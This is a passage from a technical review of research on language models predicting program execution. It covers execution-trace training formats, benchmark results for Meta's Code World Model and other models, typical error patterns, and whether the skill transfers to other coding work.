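The loop runs once, with j equal to 2, so J is `A[1:]`, everything after the first item, which is an empty list. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly worked out that there would be one pass but wrote that j was 1. It then took `A[0:]`, which is [-1] and would be the right value for J if j were 1, and eventually predicted that the program would stop with an error. Writing j down didn't prevent the mistake and may have made it harder to correct, because the following steps relied on the written value.

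In the third example, a function from the machine-learning library scikit-learn returned its input, the string "0", unchanged. The early version of CWM chose the right branch and correctly explained that the function returns its input, but then answered with the number 0. In Python, "0" and 0 are different values of different types, so the answer was wrong.

### Finding the first wrong step

The first difference between a model's written trace and the interpreter's is the model's first error. Later differences may only follow from that error. To check, a researcher can run each line on the state the model wrote just before it. If the result matches the model's next state, the model has only carried an old error forward. In the example with j and J, this check would find one mistake instead of two.

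The kind of mistake is often visible too. This short program turns a count into text:

```
1  word = "banana"
2  core = word.strip("ab")
3  count = 0
4  for ch in core:
5      count = count + 1
6  label = str(count)
```

`strip("ab")` removes every a and b from both ends of the word, which leaves "nan". The loop counts three letters, and `str` turns that count into the string "3". The table shows how different mistakes would appear in a trace.

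| Mistake | First wrong entry | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | "3" |
| Thinking that `strip` removes only the exact text "ab" | core is "banana" | "6" |
| Copying core incorrectly before the loop | core changes to "nana" | "4" |
| Skipping a pass | the loop ends with count at 2 | "2" |
| Adding 1 to the original 0 on every pass | count is 1 after the second pass | "1" |
| Leaving out the conversion to text | label is 3 | 3 |

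Writing down the state helps most directly with lost updates, the mistake that gives "1". The current value of `count` is written a line or two above, so the model doesn't have to work it out again from the start. Written steps don't help a model that misunderstands `strip`. It will write "banana", count six letters correctly and answer "6". GPT-4 did something similar when it removed the wrong string in the `removeprefix` problem. A model can also make a type error like the one in the last row after tracing everything before it correctly.

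Long traces give a model more opportunities to miscopy values and skip passes through a loop. If a model writes out ten variables after each of 1,000 steps, it has to write 10,000 values correctly, most of them unchanged from the step before. It may also reach its token limit before finishing the trace. At 50 tokens per pass, a loop with 1,002 passes would take about 50,000 tokens, roughly a hundred times the limit that Nye and colleagues worked with.

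Recording only the changes, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, makes the trace shorter and reduces copying. But the latest value of a variable may then be hundreds of lines back, among many older values of the same variable. A model that picks one of the older values has lost an update, even though the correct value is in the trace.

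## Does training on execution traces make tracking reliable?

Training on execution traces makes models much better at writing traces and at predicting what short programs do, but it doesn't make them reliable. Meta's Code World Model, which was trained on traces of more than 120 million functions, still makes errors with strings and loses track of where it is in long executions. There is also little evidence that such training helps with other programming work.

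Training on outputs alone has had limited success. When Gu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B this way, its accuracy on CRUXEval levelled off below 70%. An execution trace gives the correct state after every line, so the model can learn from each update separately.

### How researchers make the traces

Researchers can record execution traces automatically with Python's built-in `sys.settrace` function, which lets their code save the variables each time the program reaches a new line or returns a value. Finding programs to run is harder, because most functions published online come without inputs.

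In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, researchers from the University of Edinburgh and Meta solved this by having a language model write inputs and generating more with a fuzzer. They collected about 300,000 Python functions with an average of six inputs each, for a total of more than 1.5 million runs. They discarded inputs that caused errors, so a model trained on these runs learns little about predicting crashes.

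The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to write the traces itself. They compared three formats, which this function illustrates:

```
1  def f(step, n):
2      x = 1
3      while n > 0:
4          x = x + step
5          n = n - 1
6      return x
```

For f(4, 2), the loop runs twice and the function returns 9. In the first format, the model writes the full state after every line. In the second, it writes only the variables that changed.

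| Line | Full state | Changes only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | step 4, n 2, x 1 | x 1 |
| 3 | step 4, n 2, x 1 | – |
| 4 | step 4, n 2, x 5 | x 5 |
| 5 | step 4, n 1, x 5 | n 1 |
| 3 | step 4, n 1, x 5 | – |
| 4 | step 4, n 1, x 9 | x 9 |
| 5 | step 4, n 0, x 9 | n 0 |
| 3 | step 4, n 0, x 9 | – |

The third format keeps a single state and updates it in place. At each step, the model receives the program, the current position in it and one full state, then writes a new state to replace the old one. Before the second run of line 4, for example, the input shows that x is 5 but not that x used to be 1. The model therefore can't use an outdated value from earlier in the trace.

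| Format | Values written, 2 passes | Values written, 1,000 passes | Values in view after 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | 24 | 9,006 | 9,006 |
| Changes only | 5 | 2,001 | 2,001 |
| Single updated state | 24 | 9,006 | 3 |

The single state doesn't reduce the amount of writing, but it keeps the text that the model has to read short.

### Short programs and very long runs

The researchers tested each format on CRUXEval and on just under 100 MBPP programs with nested loops, whose runs were about seven times as long as CRUXEval's.

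| Training | CRUXEval | MBPP with nested loops |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 49.3% | 47.3% |
| Full state | 78.7% | 64.5% |
| Changes only | 79.7% | 77.4% |
| Single updated state | 73.3% | 73.1% |

All three formats beat training on outputs by a wide margin. On the longer programs, writing only the changes was clearly better than writing the full state. The runs that the full-state model got right averaged 58 lines, compared with 74 for the other two formats, so the full-state model apparently failed on the longest runs. One likely reason is that full states use up the 8,192-token limit sooner.

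The single updated state did worst of the three on CRUXEval, mainly because of programs that process strings. When a loop goes through a string letter by letter, a model that can see its earlier steps can use them to identify the previous letter, but a model with only the current state has to count from the start of the string on every pass.

Given a correct state, the single-state model predicted the next one correctly 96.3% of the time on CRUXEval, and it needed an average of 8.3 steps per program. If errors were independent, the model would get the output right for about 73% of the programs, which is almost exactly its actual score.

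On very long runs, the single-state model did far better than expected from that rate. The researchers tested the models on three well-known algorithms that can run for as long as the input requires. The first counts the steps in a Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers and replaces each odd number n with 3n + 1 until it reaches 1. The second simulates a four-digit binary counter, and the third computes Fibonacci numbers. The table shows how many inputs each model got right.

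| Training | Collatz | Binary counter | Fibonacci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Full state | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Changes only | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Single updated state | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 5 of 5 |

For one input to the binary counter, the single-state model made 14,055 correct predictions in a row. At 96.3% accuracy per step, even a few hundred in a row would be practically impossible, so its accuracy must be much higher on these programs, which repeat a few simple operations on a small state. The result shows that a model can predict a long run correctly if each step is easy and the state stays short. It is weaker evidence about ordinary code, since it covers only three algorithms and 23 inputs. In both the Collatz and counter tests, the model failed on the second-largest input but succeeded on the largest, so length alone doesn't explain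 its errors.

Skipping steps also shortens a trace, as when Beck and colleagues' model jumps to a breakpoint. The researchers trained a version of the single-state model to predict up to ten lines ahead and let it take whichever jump it was most confident about. On CRUXEval, it needed 2.9 steps per program, but its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 60.8%. On the binary counter, it got one input right instead of eight.

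### Meta's Code World Model

Meta used traces on a much larger scale to train its Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. The data included traces of functions, of contest solutions, and of the tests in more than 21,000 software projects. Meta also had another model rewrite many traces as explanations in ordinary English, hoping the skill would carry over more easily to other reasoning.

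Meta added the traces during mid-training, a stage between general pre-training and fine-tuning. The model first trained on 8 trillion tokens of text and code, then on another 5 trillion, about 30% of which were execution traces and recorded sessions of coding agents working on software. Meta then fine-tuned the model on examples of good answers and used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on coding and maths problems.

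The trace format is close to the "changes only" format. Before writing the next line to run, the model lists the local variables, with two dots in place of any value that hasn't changed. In the example above, the entry after the first run of line 4 would give x as 5 and show only dots for step and n. The trace omits global variables and effects outside the program.

As described earlier, none of these formats shows which names share an object. The sample traces in *CWM* contain no object numbers, and *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* leaves them to future work. A model could learn from many traces that a line can change a variable the line doesn't name, but it would still have to work out from the earlier code when this happens.

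Meta tested the model on CRUXEval's output task before and after reinforcement learning:

| Form of the answer | Before reinforcement learning | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| Output only, in trace format | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| Full trace | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| Free reasoning in words | 83.3% | 94.3% |

The paper reports accuracy of about 88% with full traces and 94.0% with free reasoning. Full traces averaged 497 tokens, less than half the 1,164 for free reasoning. Reinforcement learning improved only free reasoning, which it had rewarded. Even after training on traces, the model got a third of these short programs wrong when it answered without written steps.

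### What goes wrong inside the traces

On CRUXEval, an average of 96.9% of the states in each of the model's traces matched the real run exactly, as did 96.5% of the next lines it predicted. The model predicted 88.0% of the outputs correctly.

These figures suggest that errors cluster in certain programs. Each step takes about 23 tokens, so an average trace has roughly 20 steps. If each state independently had a 3.1% chance of being wrong, only about 53% of such traces would be error-free.

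One of Meta's examples shows how a single wrong value can spoil a trace. A function receives the string 'hosu' and the letter 'o', and its first line is:

```
i = max(sequence.index(value) - len(sequence) // 3, 0)
```

The letter 'o' is at position 1, and the string's length, 4, divided by 3 and rounded down is also 1. The difference is 0, so i is 0, but the model wrote in its trace that i was 1. It followed the rest of the function correctly and answered 'osu' instead of 'hosu'. The trace format has no room for the five operations within this line, so the model had to do them all at once. When it reasoned in words, it did them one by one and got the right answer.

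In another example, the trace was right and the reasoning was wrong. The function goes through a list and inserts a copy of an item at the current position on each pass:

```
a = 0
for i in range(len(nums)):
    nums.insert(i, nums[a])
    a += 1
```

For [1, 3, -1, 1, -2, 6], every pass inserts another 1, because each insertion moves the rest of the list one place to the right. Reasoning in words, the model did the first three passes correctly and wrote out the list, which then began with four 1s. On the fourth pass, it needed the fourth item but took the fifth, which was 3. It then checked its work and repeated the mistake. Writing out the full list didn't prevent the error, because the model still had to count to the right position.

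### Strings and lost places

In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) looked for patterns in the model's failures. With up to 8,000 tokens per answer, the model scored 85.0% on CRUXEval. Strings were the correct output for 46% of the programs but accounted for 73% of the wrong predictions, excluding traces that ran out of tokens. The model therefore failed on about 23% of programs that return a string and only 7% of the others. The Edinburgh and Meta researchers had found the same weakness in their own models, where most CRUXEval errors involved string positions or basic string functions.

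To separate the effect of strings from other difficulties, Rahmani tested programs made of simple nested functions, with no loops or branches. The model got all 70 programs right when they nested five functions on numbers, lists or other non-string data. For strings, he used only functions that the model handled correctly at least 90% of the time on their own.

| Nested string functions | Accuracy | Expected if errors were independent |
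|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 2 | 75% | 91% |
| 3 | 58% | 87% |
| 4 | 39% | 82% |
| 5 | 25% | 79% |

Accuracy fell much faster than the success rate on single functions would predict. Rahmani attributes this to the fact that the same characters can become different tokens depending on their neighbours. For example, "-." is a single token on its own, but that token doesn't appear when the model reads "a-.-.b", so a model asked to split the text at "-." may fail to find it. Each operation also creates an unusual new string, which the model has to read to perform the next one. This explanation is plausible, but Rahmani didn't test a model that reads single characters, and the strings may also have become harder because some of the functions made them longer.

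He also rewrote the programs that the model had got wrong so that more intermediate values would appear in the trace. This raised the CRUXEval score to 90.4%, but accuracy on the nested string programs rose by only 3 to 5 points. Because he changed only the failures, the scores couldn't go down, and some of the gain may come from giving the model another attempt.

The model's errors on long runs had a different cause. Rahmani gave it programs that repeatedly rearrange the values of five variables. A shorter version with three variables, renamed here, shows the typical mistake:

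```
x, y, z = 6, 6, 8
x, y, z = y, z, x
x, y, z = y, x, z
```

After the second line, x is 6, y is 8 and z is 6. The third line should change them to 8, 6 and 6. In its trace, however, the model replaced the third line with `x, y, z = z, x, y`, which isn't in the program. It then tracked the variables correctly through that line and got 6, 6 and 8.

When the model worked on its own, its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 rearrangements. When Rahmani inserted the correct next line at every step, the model still got 90% right after 128 rearrangements. If errors were independent, that would be about 99.9% accuracy per update. This is strong evidence that the model can apply simple updates reliably when each one starts from a complete written state.

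In these programs, the next line to run is always the next one in the text, so ordinary software could supply it. Programs with branches are harder because the next line depends on the variables' values, so a wrong value can lead to the wrong branch.

### A network that keeps the state internally

Written traces take a lot of compute for long runs, and one alternative is a network that can carry the state internally. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares transformers with linear recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a fixed-size memory, as the LSTM in "Learning to Execute" did. Their updates have a simpler mathematical form than the LSTM's, so researchers can train them on all parts of a text at the same time.

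The training texts were Python sessions that repeatedly rearrange five variables. Occasional print statements reveal part of the current state, such as the value of one variable. Between print statements, the network has to track the variables by itself. These texts are closer to ordinary code than a trace that gives every value after every line, because they resemble a program that logs its progress.

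Siems and colleagues trained models with 280 million parameters on sessions of up to 64 commands, with a print statement after every one, two, four or eight commands. They then tested the models on sessions of 128 commands, with a print statement after every 16. Only one type of linear recurrent network tracked the variables reliably, and the transformer didn't learn to track them. Qwen3-0.6B, a small transformer already trained on general text, learned to follow simple swaps when they fine-tuned it, but only if the print statements were frequent.

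The difference between the successful network and a nearly identical one that failed comes down to the range of a single number, β. For each token, the network chooses a direction in its memory and uses β to decide how strongly to change the memory along that direction. Suppose the memory holds two values, u and v, and the network chooses the direction of their difference. The update is then:

u → u − (β/2)(u − v)

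v → v + (β/2)(u − v)

| β | New values if u = 3 and v = 7 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 7 |
| 1 | 5 and 5 |
| 2 | 7 and 3 |

With β = 2, the update swaps the values exactly. With β = 1, it replaces both with their average, which erases the difference between them. The network that failed could only use β from 0 to 1, while the successful one could use β up to 2. Siems and colleagues found one component in the successful network's twelfth layer that consistently set β close to 2. Accuracy dropped when they restricted this component, but not when they restricted any other in the layer.

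Tracking is harder when the input doesn't show what a line did. Siems and colleagues give the example of a program that swaps two variables with a probability of one half. Until a print statement reveals the result, the network has to treat both orders as equally likely. It should then discard the wrong order and raise the probability of the correct one back to 1. Raising the probability requires division, which a linear update can't do. Without division, the stored number halves each time this happens, and after 20 times it is less than a millionth of its original size.

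Most tests of execution prediction avoid random programs, but similar uncertainty arises when a model skips a computationally demanding calculation and must estimate the result. The experiments also used small networks on one artificial task. Siems and colleagues note that earlier improvements of this kind have brought only modest gains in general language models.

### Rewarding correct intermediate values

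Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so a model can earn the full reward by guessing correctly or by making two errors that cancel out. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeThinker, a method that also rewards correct intermediate values. The model divides a program into blocks, reasons about each block in words and then writes down the variables' values. An automated checker compares these values with those from an actual run.

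Each block has a weight that depends on how many branches and loops it contains. The model earns up to 2 points for the blocks and another 2 for the final output, but it earns nothing for any block after its first mistake. It gets the points for the output only if every block is right. Suppose a program has three blocks with weights of 1, 2 and 1:

| First mistake | Points for blocks | Points for a correct output | Total |
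|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third block | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Second block | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First block | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on programs from LeetCode, a website with programming exercises. The trained model, CodeThinker, scored 76.9% on CRUXEval's output task, compared with 68.7% for the original model when given a worked example. The strongest competing method, CodeReasoner, which rewards only final answers, reached 73.5%. CodeThinker's lead was smaller on LiveCodeBench, where it scored 86.3% and CodeReasoner scored 84.6%.

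The method's reward depends on the values and not on the explanation that precedes them, so a model can still guess a value or get it from a faulty argument. Qin and colleagues therefore go too far when they say the method completely solves the problem of models earning rewards without sound reasoning.

The method also doesn't teach a model to follow every update. It treats a whole loop as one block, so the model only has to give the values after the loop ends. In one of Qin and colleagues' examples, a loop adds up the numbers from 0 to 999, and the model writes just the total, 499,500, which it could get from a formula. Using a formula is a sensible way to predict an output, but it means that better scores from this training could reflect better shortcuts as well as better tracking.

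### Does the skill carry over to other programming work?

Meta tested this by training several 8-billion-parameter models on different mixes of data. The added sources were pull requests (records of changes that programmers proposed to real projects), execution traces, and agent sessions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that a model has to fix.

| Data in mid-training | CRUXEval outputs | CRUXEval inputs | SWE-bench Verified |
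|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| All three | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Adding execution traces to training raised the score on CRUXEval output prediction by 29.3 points but left the SWE-bench Verified score practically unchanged. The score on CRUXEval input prediction rose by only 5.7 points, so the model mainly learned to follow programs forwards, as it had practised. Chen and colleagues see the ablation as a reason to measure execution prediction separately from coding-agent performance.

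The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit, because with 500 problems and scores near 18%, the standard error of each score is about 1.7 points, and a real gain of a few points could go unnoticed. An agent working on SWE-bench can also run the code, which makes it less useful to predict what the code will do. The finished Code World Model solved 53.9% of these problems with a single attempt each, but the ablation provides no evidence that the traces contributed to that score.

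Writing a function without running it should depend more on knowing what code does, but the evidence that trace training helps with this is also weak. The Edinburgh and Meta researchers mixed traces into general training on code and tested the models on HumanEval. When "changes only" traces made up 10% of the data, the score rose from 56.7% to 58.5%, a difference of three problems. With single-state traces, it fell to 53.7%. The researchers concluded that the traces offered little improvement. In a much earlier experiment by Nye and colleagues, trace training made the model worse at writing code.

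The Code World Model also had no clear advantage at judging whether a program will ever stop. On 230 Python programs, half of which run forever, it scored 94% with reasoning, the same as Qwen3-32B. Without reasoning, it scored 37% and Qwen3-32B scored 49%, both below the 50% that always answering "it stops" would have scored. The two models differ in many ways besides their training on traces, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of that training.

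The evidence from program repair is more encouraging. NExT (Ni et al., 2024) improved repair by including the faulty program's trace in the prompt, with loops shortened to the first two passes and the last one. Because the model received the real values and didn't have to predict them, the gain shows that traces are useful input for repair, but not that learning to predict them makes a model better at it. Rahmani's review of later studies describes mixed results from training on traces and suggests that they may be more useful when a model receives them with the problem.

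*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) comes closer to testing the predicted run itself. The model simulates running a program it wrote, then uses the predicted output to correct the program. The paper reports promising results, but only for single-file contest problems. The method's main limitation is difficult calculation, such as multiplying large numbers, which an interpreter would do without error.

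CodeThinker's results also suggest some transfer. Qin and colleagues report average gains of 5.3 points on maths problems and 3.1 points on predicting outputs in 17 programming languages, without extra training in either. However, predicting outputs in another language is still the same task, and the maths gain could come from practice at careful step-by-step reasoning. Comparing CodeThinker with a model trained for just as long on reasoning problems without code would show whether following programs helps beyond that practice.
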